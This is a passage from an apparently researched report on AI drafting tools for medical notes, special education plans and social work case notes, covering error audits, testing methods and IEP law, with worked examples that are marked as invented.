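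The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers a test with more direct consequences, because a public agency used it to choose products. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave the same two simulated recordings to every company that bid to supply doctors with AI transcription tools, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Among the 20 tools that the agency approved:

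- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and 6 did so in both.

These figures are the shares of tools that made an error in at least one of two notes. If both notes were equally likely to contain invented content, 9 tools out of 20 would mean about one note in four contained it. The mental health result matters most for social care, where such details may be the main reason for an assessment.

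Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had arisen in testing and not in doctors' appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. But the agency approved all 20 tools after seeing the errors. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research body, points out that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, which is a stronger reservation than Crawford's.

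### Errors in people's own notes

People's notes contain errors too, as the two contradictory entries about the father in *Re A* showed, so a tool's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with.

The US Veterans Health Administration made the broadest comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with chest pain, they averaged 42.2 out of 50 and the tools' notes averaged 34.8. For a patient with heart failure, the averages were 38.4 and 32.8 (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes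 in primary care*, 2026). The gap was largest in thoroughness, followed by organisation and usefulness (HealthDay, 2026).

The conditions favoured the human writers, who could work from a recording with no patients waiting. But they weren't professional scribes, who might have done better. Taylor Anderson, a researcher who has tested such tools, told Federal Practitioner that the study did not test the usual arrangement, in which a clinician edits the AI's draft.

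Other comparisons are mixed. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, and these contained slightly more unsupported statements than the AI's notes but fewer omissions. They also cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Fox and colleagues report that Palm (2025), a software company's study of its own product, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They add that the 20% figure reflects the standard used as much as the quality of the physicians' notes.

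Older studies conflicted in the same way. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, models adapted to the task invented facts less often than human experts did. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than the AI's on correctness (4.90 vs. 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 vs. 4.06).

People do better than AI tools most often on completeness. A professional knows why she asked a question, so she knows which answers matter. But none of these studies tested the usual alternative in social work, a note that someone types in the evening from memory and a few scribbled lines. A tool could do worse than a doctor working from a recording and still do better than a social worker writing from memory.

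### Speech that tools handle badly

The invented phrases that Koenecke and colleagues found came from a 2023 version of Whisper, but newer commercial products also invent details where the audio is unclear. In the August 2026 audit, one patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Where a patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues conclude that the tools invented details to fill gaps instead of marking them as unknown. The audit doesn't show whether the speech recognition or the language model introduced these details, or how often the tools invent details when a speaker is hard to understand.

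Of the five recordings in the veterans' study, two featured speakers with accents, one was noisy and one had both people talking through masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The noisy visit, about back pain, had the widest gap in scores, with the AI notes averaging 20.3 out of 50 and the human ones 43.8. The clinicians scored higher there than they did on chest pain or heart failure, so people could evidently follow the recording. The gap was also wider for the visit with masks. One noisy recording is too few to separate the effect of noise from the difficulty of the case, but the gap is large enough to justify testing a tool with a television on.

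The veterans' study didn't cover children or people with impaired speech, two groups common in special education and social care. Developers train speech recognition mainly on adults with typical speech. Young children pronounce words differently and leave sentences unfinished. Someone with cerebral palsy or aphasia may speak slowly, with long pauses, and in the Whisper study, long pauses were associated with more invented text. Tools will probably make more errors with these speakers, though the recent studies give no error rate for them. These speakers are also often the least able to read the note and object to mistakes.

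If a child answers by nodding or pointing at a picture, an audio recording doesn't capture the answer, so the software can't use it. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study in which adding video removed almost all omissions from medication histories, but few families would welcome a camera on a home visit.

Buyers don't always ask about this. Supply Ontario had the companies describe how they controlled bias, including errors with particular accents, but didn't require test results.

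### Running a test before adoption

A supplier's figure can't replace a local test. Fox and colleagues mention a company that advertised a 90.2% capture rate but counted missing facts only if they were major or critical. NHS England requires health organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate, and a council can do the same, provided it also asks which cases the company used and what it counted as an error. Staff satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy either. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry body, treats satisfaction as a separate requirement.

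Before testing a drafting tool, the organisation should decide what result would lead it to reject the tool. When Supply Ontario scored companies, accuracy counted for 4% of the total and a presence in Ontario for 30%. It set no minimum score for accuracy, so a company could have scored zero on accuracy and still been approved.

#### Which cases to use

Staff can act out visits, which avoids exposing real families to an untested product. They should improvise from a short brief instead of reading a script. In the August audit, 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations contained an error, compared with 18.3% of those from scenarios the team had written and seeded with traps. Tidy dialogue may make a tool look better than it is. The conversations should include things that tools are known to get wrong:

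- a topic on the form that nobody raises;
- a speaker who corrects themselves;
- an answer that the microphone doesn't pick up;
- a referral that the worker plans but hasn't made;
- a phone call, after which any description of the home is an invention;
- a grandmother and a mother with different histories;
- a child, a strong accent, an interpreter, someone with impaired speech, and a television.

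Staff can also run one case twice, changing only the person's sex, to look for the kind of difference LSE found in care summaries. For a tool that drafts from documents, they can replace the acted visit with a fictional pupil's file that deliberately includes an outdated test score.

The evaluators should run the tool themselves, with the template that staff will use, and keep its first draft. In Ontario, the companies generated their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

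#### Which review standard to apply

The reviewers need a written standard before they see any drafts. For each conversation, two practitioners should listen to the recording and list the facts the note must contain, since a reader can't easily notice what is missing. An AI checker isn't a substitute for this step because, in related work by the same researchers, AI reviewers reliably detected added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions.

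The standard should also define in advance which arguable cases count as errors. For records that may reach a court, a conclusion that nobody stated should count as an error, however reasonable it is. A fact under the wrong heading should also be an error, but counted separately. An error is serious if it could change what the next worker, the IEP team or a judge does. Two reviewers should mark each note independently, and a third should settle their differences. The organisation can then report one rate for all errors and another for serious errors.

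Some of the notes should be ones that staff wrote about the same conversations in their usual way, from memory and jottings. If the reviewers don't know which notes are which, the comparison shows whether the tool improves on current practice.

#### How many notes to check

A small test can reveal a bad tool but can't show that a tool is safe. The table assumes one note per conversation and gives 95% ranges.

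| Notes checked | Plausible true rate if 30% contain an error | Highest plausible rate if none contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 10% |
| 60 | 20% to 43% | 5% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 3% |
| 300 | 25% to 35% | 1% |

Sixty notes is a reasonable minimum for testing a single tool. If serious errors occur in 5% of notes, as the Davis physicians reported, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If two reviewers each check every note, at half an hour per note, they will spend 60 hours in total. A small school district can't spare that, but several districts could share a test. Comparing products takes far more work. To distinguish reliably between a tool that makes errors in 30% of notes and one that makes errors in 20%, an organisation would need to check roughly 290 notes from each, or somewhat fewer if both tools write up the same conversations.

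If the tool passes, a short pilot on real cases can follow. The Davis survey asked physicians about four kinds of error and how severe each was, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to, so a pilot should allow for missing responses. Someone other than the person who signs the draft should check a few randomly chosen drafts against the audio, because the Davis ratings depended on memory.

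The test result holds only until the product changes. Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version number for any of the three tools they tested, so a buyer may not know when one has changed. An organisation that keeps its test recordings and lists of required facts can rerun 20 of the same conversations every few months, and whenever the supplier announces an update. Twenty notes are too few to detect a small decline, but they will show whether the tool has begun to fail on cases it used to get right.

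## Drafting a special education plan

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 57% of the 275 licensed special education teachers in CDT's survey used AI to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% of 378 teachers the year before. Because the samples were small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 26 percentage points. CDT also broadened its question from ChatGPT and other generative AI platforms in 2024 to AI in general in 2025, so some teachers may have counted features built into software they already had. K-12 Dive notes that the teachers worked in grades 6 to 12, so the results don't cover elementary schools or preschools.

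The share who had used AI to write a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%, or about 41 of the 275 teachers. The published results don't show how many rely on AI entirely, because a teacher who did this once for one student counts the same as a teacher who does it for every student, and teachers who accepted the draft unchanged aren't separated from those who rewrote it. Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote CDT's paper on AI and IEPs, said in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns* that the survey doesn't give the share of teachers who develop whole plans with AI, because some use it only for the narrative or for ideas about accommodations.

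Only 17% of all the teachers in the CDT survey had received guidance on monitoring and checking AI systems. CDT also found that 64% of parents and 63% of students with a plan thought using AI for these plans was a good idea, though its question described AI as helping the teacher. States give conflicting advice. Georgia tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, according to Blad, while the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* accepts AI in evaluation and progress monitoring if staff oversee it.

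### How much time it saves

Most figures for the time a plan takes come from vendors or individual teachers. iTherapy, a company that won a federal small-business award for an IEP tool, estimates that drafting takes 6 to 10 hours per plan, plus 3 to 4 hours for each annual review. The company has a reason to choose a high number because it sells a product meant to reduce paperwork. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a paper on drafting software, repeats the estimate. In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), Casey Celeste, a special education teacher enthusiastic about AI, gives a lower estimate of four to six hours for a solid plan and says AI has cut that by more than half.

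*How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reported in October that AI tools had cut one district's preparation time in half, and included experts' advice that using them requires thoughtful training and privacy protections. Faster preparation helps little, though, if the team then spends the meeting correcting the draft.

CDT cites research suggesting that teachers who use AI every week may save up to six weeks over a school year. That figure covers teachers in general and everything they use AI for, so it can't be used to estimate the time saved on IEPs.

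Even if AI does halve drafting time, the benefit may be smaller than it sounds. For a teacher with 15 students, drafting takes 120 hours a year at eight hours a plan, the middle of the vendor's range. Halving that saves 60 hours, or about an hour and forty minutes in each of 36 school weeks. Elizabeth Bettini, a Boston University researcher whom Blad interviewed, has found that special education teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management. Many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs. Bettini recommends protected time in the school day and office staff to schedule meetings and make copies.

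### Part by part

Schools have more data for the present levels section than for any other part of the plan. A teacher can enter dated test scores, work samples and her own observations into an approved AI tool and ask for a paragraph that uses nothing else. She can then easily check the paragraph against what she entered. The team still has to decide which data are current, whether a poor test result was typical, and how the disability affects the child's classwork. Parents often know things that scores don't show, such as that homework takes three hours and ends in tears. Leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt helps, because a model given the word "autism" may add traits that are common among autistic children but that this child doesn't have.

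Teachers told researchers that making annual goals individual, measurable, achievable and timebound is among the most challenging parts of writing an IEP, Blad reports. According to *Informing Intervention*, a paper on goals for autistic students, a good goal names an observable behaviour, the conditions in which the student will show it, the level to reach, the deadline, and a way to measure progress. AI is good at filling in whichever of these a rough goal lacks. Yuan and Hart Barnett (2026), in *Developing Quality IEP Goals in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, teach prompting strategies for this, using a first-grader with autism as their example. But choosing the skills is the team's job. A child has perhaps four or five goals for a year, and whether to work on asking for help or on handwriting depends on what the family and teachers think will matter most.

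The services and minutes in a plan commit the school's staff time, and the family can enforce them. A model has no basis for proposing an amount. If asked for one, it will probably give a common figure such as 30 minutes twice a week, regardless of the child's needs. The team should set the frequency, location and duration, and a person should type them. These details should be specific, since the Los Angeles district lost its case over a vague range of sessions. Under IDEA, services should also be based on peer-reviewed research as far as practicable. Blad reports that AI apps sometimes invent studies or misrepresent their findings, so a teacher has to open a study before citing it. AI is useful for checking the finished plan for needs without goals and goals without services to support them.

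The team also decides how much time the child spends apart from nondisabled classmates. Filling in that part of the draft before the meeting means proposing a placement before anyone has discussed one.

If a teacher asks for accommodations, a chatbot will readily list twenty, but every teacher the child has must follow each one, and a plan with too many gets ignored. Danielle Waterfield, a University of Virginia researcher and former special education teacher, recalls a colleague who had 30 students in one class, 20 of whom were entitled to preferential seating. It is better to ask for options and keep only those that the student has tried and found useful. Some accommodations, such as having an adult read a reading test aloud, change what the test measures, and state rules limit these.

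For progress measures, AI can draft a recording sheet or suggest ways to collect evidence. Celeste asks ChatGPT how to find out whether a child who doesn't speak knows the alphabet, and it suggests activities. The team decides who will take the measurements, how often, and what result would require another meeting. A model shouldn't write a progress report without scores, because it is likely to write that the child is "making adequate progress" whether or not anyone has measured it.

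### Experiments on AI-written goals

Researchers have tested AI on goals more than on any other part of the plan. Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals with or without ChatGPT for children with autism. The ChatGPT group wrote higher-rated goals in less time, and their goals covered the children's particular strengths and needs more fully.

Rakap and Balikci then ran a similar trial with 30 special education teachers of autistic preschoolers, published as *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024). Both groups received written guidelines for SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and one group also received a handout on using ChatGPT while writing goals. The ChatGPT group's goals scored significantly higher.

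Some of that gain may have come from the handout, which gave one group extra coaching. The ChatGPT group also wrote proportionally more goals on communication, social skills, movement and sensory needs, and self-care, while the control group wrote more on preacademic skills and behaviour. A wider spread might mean that the software reminded teachers of needs they had neglected, or that it steered them towards the areas it associates with autism. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce well-formed goals.

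Waterfield and colleagues (2025) had 56 special educators in 22 states write goals from a student's profile, which covered the disability, past performance and areas of need, and then use ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. Experienced special educators rated both sets on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and they found no statistically significant difference. Most of the participating teachers thought the AI goals were at least as good as a teacher's. Edutopia quotes the researchers' conclusion that such tools can reduce workload "without compromising the quality of IEP goals".

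That conclusion is a little stronger than the study design supports. The teachers had already thought about the student before they opened ChatGPT, so the AI version benefited from work they would skip if they started with the chatbot. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't prove that the two sets of goals are equally good, though it does count against the idea that AI goals are plainly worse.

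Later research is limited. *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* followed six Greek teachers, too few to compare scores, and only some of them used the chatbot. A 2026 literature review in the National Association of Special Education Teachers' *Special Educator e-Journal* concludes that AI may help less experienced teachers write better goals, while experienced teachers often do about as well without it. This pattern makes sense if the model mainly supplies the form of a good goal, which experienced teachers already know. Models have improved a great deal since these trials, and a current one would probably score higher on form.

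The Greek researchers used the Revised Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument, which covers, among other things, whether a skill is useful in daily life and whether an observer could measure it. A rater can judge these by reading the goal, but can't tell from the text whether the baseline is right, whether the child mastered the skill last spring, or whether the target is too easy. Better models won't remove this limit on the ratings. The trials also didn't measure how much the students then learned.

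### One goal, from generic draft to real data

Daniel is a hypothetical fourth-grader with dyslexia. His teacher asks a chatbot for an annual reading goal for a student like him and gets this:

> By the end of the school year, Daniel will improve his reading fluency and comprehension with 80% accuracy in four out of five trials.

The teacher has better information than the chatbot did. On fourth-grade passages this week, Daniel typically read 55 words correctly in a minute and got 8 wrong. That is 55 out of 63, or 87%, so he has already passed the 80% target. He also doesn't have much of a comprehension problem. He answers nine out of ten questions correctly when someone reads a passage to him, but four when he reads it himself. Most of his mistakes are on long words.

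She tries again, this time giving the chatbot his current reading speed. The new draft says that within a year Daniel will read 120 words correctly per minute from an unfamiliar fourth-grade passage, with 95% accuracy. A rater would probably score this goal well. But 120 is close to an average for the grade, and nothing in Daniel's record suggests that he can reach it. He would have to gain 65 words per minute in about 36 school weeks, or 1.8 a week.

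His record suggests slower progress. Under last year's plan he gained 21 words in 30 weeks, or 0.7 a week. In an eight-week trial of daily small-group lessons on long words, he gained nine, or about 1.1 a week. Projecting each rate over the coming year gives:

55 + (36 × 0.7) ≈ 80

55 + (36 × 1.1) ≈ 95

The team, including his parents, chooses 95, because it is ambitious and he has shown he can learn at that speed. Eight weeks is a short trial and reading scores jump about, so the team also agrees to look again at midyear. The goal becomes:

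> By 4 December 2027, Daniel will read aloud at least 95 words correctly in one minute from an unfamiliar fourth-grade passage, with no more than four errors. Every two weeks, his teacher will test him on three passages and take the middle score. Daniel will have met the goal when he reaches this level on two checks in a row. His baseline on 4 December 2026 was 55 words correct with eight errors.

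The rest of the plan follows from the same data. The target assumes the daily lessons from the trial, so the services section has to provide them at the same length and group size. Daniel understands what he hears, so text-to-speech software is a sensible accommodation for his science and social studies texts, though he can't use it during the fluency checks. The goal line rises from 55 to 95 words a minute, and he should be reading about 66 after ten weeks. If four checks in a row fall below the line, the team meets.

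AI could have done much of this, including the arithmetic and the final wording, but the teacher would still have had to tell it about the trial lessons and decide how much to ask of Daniel. Her extra work took perhaps twenty minutes, most of it spent finding scores she already had.

### Georgetown's test of two products

Some products generate an entire plan within seconds, not just a suggested goal. In 2025, students at Georgetown University's Foo Law Lab tested two of them, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, and published a summary titled *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*. They entered descriptions of invented students into the demonstration versions on the companies' websites.

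The same description never produced the same plan twice, despite many attempts. Some of the variation affected what the child would receive. For a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one Playground draft included a quiet space for prayer and leave for religious holidays without academic penalty. Another had no section on religious needs and instead included a monthly cultural and religious discussion group.

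The lab argues that recommendations that vary randomly for identical students can't be called individualized. A defender of the products could reply that two competent IEP teams would also write different plans for the same child. But each team could give a reason for its choice, which the parents could dispute. Drafts that differ only because of random word choice have no such reason behind their differences.

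The students also submitted descriptions of an autistic boy and an autistic girl that were identical except for gender. MagicSchool credited the boy, but not the girl, with strengths in subjects "related to technology and science", though neither description mentioned any interests. Playground's social science goals for a female student prioritised women's roles in history, while a male student's had no such focus. Because the output changes on every run, one differing pair can't show that gender caused the difference. That would take many runs for each gender, and the summary gives examples without rates. The women's history goal is harder to attribute to chance, since it relates directly to the one word that changed.

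Both products filled gaps with invented details. MagicSchool added social communication, sensory and transition difficulties to a plan because the student had a diagnosis of autism. When a prompt lacked essential information, Playground made the student a fifth-grader working on self-regulation. It called one unnamed student Jordan. A teacher would notice the wrong name at once, but a plausible sensory problem could go unnoticed until the meeting, or longer if the parents assumed the school had seen something they hadn't. The drafts also used more negative language for mental health conditions than for physical ones.

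Nearly all the plans from both products set the mark for success at 80%, a figure that people also overuse, as the lab acknowledges. It suits some skills but makes no sense for others, such as crossing the road, where a child who succeeds only 80% of the time is in danger.

These results are more than a year old, and a demonstration version may differ from what a district buys. Playground's code page listed Llama 2, a 2023 model, among its components, and current models are much better at following instructions. A product that draws on a student's real file also has less to invent. Some of the faults probably remain, though. Language models still choose words with some randomness, and the August 2026 audit of medical tools found that commercial products still filled gaps with invented details. A district can repeat the main checks in an afternoon by entering one fictional student ten times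 as a boy and ten times as a girl, then once more without the grade.

The lab proposes that IEP generators produce bulleted outlines instead of prose, so that a qualified person has to consider and develop each suggestion. A teacher couldn't paste in the output as a finished plan, and a bullet such as "sensory needs?" would prompt questions that a fluent paragraph wouldn't. However, outlines would lose much of the time saving, and a hurried teacher could paste one into another chatbot and ask for paragraphs. The proposal suits goals and services, where the thinking matters most. It makes less sense for present levels, where the teacher has already supplied the facts and the software only has to put them into sentences.

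### The legal test for an adequate plan

A court reviewing an IEP asks whether the school followed IDEA's procedures and whether the plan itself was good enough. The Supreme Court's 2017 *Endrew F.* ruling governs the second question.

Endrew was an autistic boy in Colorado. By fourth grade his parents believed his progress had stalled, and his IEPs largely repeated the same goals from year to year. They moved him to a private school, where he did much better, and asked the district to pay. The lower court ruled for the district because his plans offered slightly more than a minimal benefit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard and required a plan aimed at progress suited to the child's circumstances. For most children in regular classrooms, this means passing and moving up each year. When that isn't realistic, the goals must still be ambitious for the child. In 2018 the trial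 court applied the new standard and ruled for the parents.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an IEP "is not a form document", and that a team must consider the child's achievement, disability and potential for growth. A generic AI draft can fail to meet this standard by setting a target the child has already met, like Daniel's 80%, or by repeating last year's goals, which was the complaint in Endrew's case. A teacher who gives a chatbot the old plan and asks for an update will probably get the same goals reworded, and the new wording may hide the repetition.

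Boilerplate goals predate AI. Blad reports that many teachers already use software with menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who co-wrote the 2025 study with Waterfield, is reviewing 1,100 IEPs from before consumer chatbots, and can often tell which ones came from the same teacher because the language and objectives repeat. AI drafts are harder to recognise as boilerplate because they can mention a child's love of trains in every section and still contain goals that would suit any fourth-grader.

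The standard also protects schools, because the Court said that a plan must be reasonable but need not be ideal. A formulaic goal may pass, whether a person or an AI wrote it, if the team can show the data behind it and explain why it chose that target. Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers keep a record of their edits to show how they reached the final document. That record would help a district give the explanation that courts expect.

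A plan can also fail legally because of how the school made it. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court found that a Tennessee district had effectively decided against one kind of autism program before it met the parents, denying them a real part in the decision. Schools may bring a draft to the meeting, but a complete plan that AI generated in seconds can look settled, and a team short of time has little reason to reopen it. Parents can take part more easily if the school sends them the draft early, marks it as a draft, and leaves the services and placement blank.

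Courts have said little so far about AI in these plans. In NASET's June 2026 issue, the special education law scholar Perry Zirkel identifies a May 2026 federal decision in Utah as the first in this area of litigation to involve AI. The AI error was in the parents' legal argument, which cited cases that didn't exist, and their attorney had to pay the school district $7,000.

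## Drafting case notes from recorded visits

A teacher can check a draft IEP against test scores, but a social worker writing up a home visit has often had only her memory and a page of notes. A tool that records the visit gives her source material as well as a draft. Councils have adopted these tools quickly. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 UK councils were using the best-known one, Beam's Magic Notes, by February 2025. Parker also mentions Minute, which the UK government's AI team built for local authorities.

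Individual use is harder to count. Stephenson and Samuel's *AI in social work* cites an October 2024 poll in which 21% of 713 social workers had used AI, and Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports a further rise the following year. People who answer a trade magazine's poll may not be typical of the profession. The amount of paperwork social workers do helps explain the tools' appeal. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families.

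### From the visit to the file

Dumfries and Galloway allows staff to use Magic Notes for any meeting, from a supervision session to a conversation with a child about school. The worker records on a phone or laptop, and the software produces a transcript, a summary and a list of suggested actions, using prompts the council agreed with the supplier. The worker edits the text and copies it into Mosaic, the council's case management system. The note then belongs to the worker, Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar, and line managers check that notes are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. This check is useful, but it tests style, and a note that sounds like the worker wrote it can still contain a false sentence.

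The council trained 1,100 staff and made the training compulsory, but left the use of the tool to them. About 300 use it regularly.

Elsewhere, some social workers record the visit but write the note themselves, while others never record anyone and talk to the tool afterwards, CASCAIDr (2026) reports. One social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis told Beam's evaluators that she spends 20 minutes telling the app what the person said and what she thinks about it. She still has to change the draft, but she said the app cuts the time an assessment takes by at least half. Dictation has the advantage over recording of including the worker's reasoning and observations in the source material, but the person's words can later be checked only against the worker's memory.

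Many workers prefer to use the tools in meetings with other professionals, partly because some of the people they visit have bad memories of recorded police interviews. But one participant in Beam's evaluation said the tool missed information in team meetings that covered several clients, and that colleagues couldn't fix the result by editing it.

Councils also disagree about when recording is safe. Some forbid it for statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding work, while others encourage it in these cases if the person agrees and the worker reviews the draft. Dumfries and Galloway ran its pilot in its adult protection team, partly because the work was complex and partly because the team was short of staff. Some police forces ban AI transcription in meetings they attend, so similar child protection conferences can leave very different records.

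### What social workers reported

Nearly all the social workers interviewed for *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study, said the tools helped them. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told a CELCIS audience that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. One used the time to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law requires. Another could see four times as many people a month, according to *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the British professional association's magazine, *Professional Social Work*.

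The same people, including the most enthusiastic users, described errors. The most serious was the draft that reported suicidal thoughts. The social worker said the client had "at no point" talked about suicide, and she removed the passage before it reached the council's system. If she had missed it, the next worker would have read a warning of suicide risk that seemed to come from a colleague's own conversation with the client.

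Some drafts contained the wrong people's names, or passages that one worker called "gibberish". Tools also misheard accents and dialects. Some drafts recorded the weather or the family's pets instead of the parents' intense arguments and the distress these caused their child. Every remark in such a draft may be accurate, but the software can't tell a passing remark from the reason for the visit unless someone has told it why the worker went.

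Social workers also complained that the drafts were academic, formal and less person-centred than the profession now expects. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. An adult who asks for their childhood file will read any such wording left in it as the social worker's own.

Some errors got through. One social worker had seen a child's file that included wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly.

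Interviews can show that these errors happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen. The researchers spoke to people who had used the tools, and these people may be keener on them than colleagues who gave up. Interviewees could also describe only the errors that somebody had noticed. None of them thought errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen signs of errors in colleagues' work. Either the researchers happened to interview more careful workers, or some interviewees were missing their own errors.

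One incident is weak evidence of how often AI invents such reports. Suppose 30 interviewees had each drafted 150 notes, or 4,500 in all, and signers caught one invented report of suicidal thoughts. If signers catch every such invention, the rate is one in 4,500 notes. If they catch one in ten, it is one in 450. A council that drafts 50,000 notes a year would then have about 11 of these inventions in the first case and 111 in the second, of which signers would miss about 100, leaving them in people's files.

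The study didn't compare the drafts with what social workers write unaided. Parker accepts that carefully used tools may produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own.

### What councils measure

Councils could measure how often drafts are wrong, but most have not. CASCAIDr reports that their evaluations mainly measure hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and the length of waiting lists, and that almost none examine the fairness of decisions or the experience of the people described. One social worker told the institute's researchers that her team discussed how much time the tool had saved "rather than a quality aspect".

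The most detailed published evaluation has the same emphasis. Beam commissioned it from Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. They analysed how 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden used Magic Notes between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Staff gave the tool an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. Ealing, another London council, calculated that it cut its adult care staff's administration time by 44% to 50%. The accuracy findings came from the interviews, and the researchers didn't count errors by comparing notes with recordings. One worker said the tool "can add in detail based on what's not been discussed", and another said it was almost making professional judgements.

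The pattern is the same in probation. The Ministry of Justice reports a 75% cut in note-taking time from a pilot of its transcription tool, with a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. It quotes an officer who had ten appointments in one day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before leaving, though that was at 8pm.

Whether the saved time benefits families depends on what the employer does with it. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Morgan says Dumfries and Galloway won't use the time to increase caseloads. Before adopting the tool, the council studied how its staff spent their time, and it planned to repeat the study after a year of full use to see whether they spend more of it with children.

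Some better-funded councils have gone further and asked people with experience of care how they felt about the tools. For the public, checking seems to matter most. Jed Meers told the same webinar that, in a survey experiment with English carers, approval fell sharply when the scenario didn't mention a social worker checking the summary (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). National evidence remains thin enough that the Department for Education was still asking for submissions to *AI & technology in children's social care* until May 2026.

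A council can learn about the tool's mistakes from the edits its staff already make. If it keeps the tool's first draft beside the signed note, it can take 50 pairs and sort the changes into invented statements, omissions, wrong names and tone. The results will show which prompts to rewrite, though they won't include errors that everyone missed.

### What a fluent summary loses

A case note can accurately summarise what people said and still leave out what a later reader most needs. In an invented example, a social worker visits eight-year-old Ellis at home. His mother, Kayleigh, is in the kitchen with the door open, and says that her partner Dean is at work. The social worker asks Ellis how things are at home. He looks towards the kitchen and says nothing for about ten seconds. Then he says, "It's all right. They do shouting. Not all the time." When she asks what he does when that happens,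 he says, "I go under my bed with Biscuit", the dog. Kayleigh calls out, "He's fine, he just likes it under there." The social worker goes into the kitchen and asks her whether anyone gets hurt. "Not really," she says. "Not like before." The kitchen door has a hole in it, which nobody mentions.

A poor note of this exchange might read:

> Ellis seemed settled and said things are all right at home. He disclosed that his parents sometimes argue, and he copes by going to his bedroom and turning to the family pet. Mum confirmed that Ellis is fine and denied any physical violence. No concerns were noted about home conditions.

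The note reads well, and a busy signer might approve it. The third sentence is the worst because it records Kayleigh's answer as a denial, when she had hedged and referred to something that had happened before. A later worker who learns of an earlier assault will conclude that she lied. The note also attributes the shouting to Ellis's parents, but he said "they", Dean may not be his father, and nobody asked who he meant.

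The note also replaces the child's own words with "coping strategy", which sounds like something a therapist taught him. A boy who says he goes under the bed with the dog may be hiding because he is frightened. A rule that pets are irrelevant would have removed the most revealing detail in the conversation.

The silence matters because it came between the question and Ellis's answer. A recording contains the pause, but a transcript usually leaves it out, so the model drafting the note has no sign that he hesitated. The microphone could not have captured his glance at the kitchen, the open door or the hole. The model had no information about the state of the flat, but it wrote "no concerns".

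A good note keeps all of this:

> **3 December 2026, 4.10pm. Home visit.** Present: Ellis (8) and his mother, Kayleigh. Kayleigh said her partner, Dean, was at work. I spoke to Ellis in the living room. Kayleigh was in the kitchen with the door open and could hear us.
>
> I asked Ellis how things were at home. He looked towards the kitchen and did not answer for about ten seconds. He then said, "It's all right. They do shouting. Not all the time." I did not ask who "they" were. I asked what he does when there is shouting. He said, "I go under my bed with Biscuit" (the dog). Kayleigh called out, "He's fine, he just likes it under there."
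>
> I asked Kayleigh whether anyone gets hurt. She said, "Not really. Not like before." I did not ask what she meant by "before".
>
> **Seen:** a hole about 10 cm across in the kitchen door, at adult shoulder height. Nobody mentioned it and I did not ask.
>
> **My view:** Ellis may have held back because his mother could hear. Kayleigh's answer does not rule out violence now, and suggests there was some in the past.
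>
> **Next:** see Ellis alone at school on 7 December. Speak to Kayleigh when Dean is not there and ask about "before". Check our earlier records.

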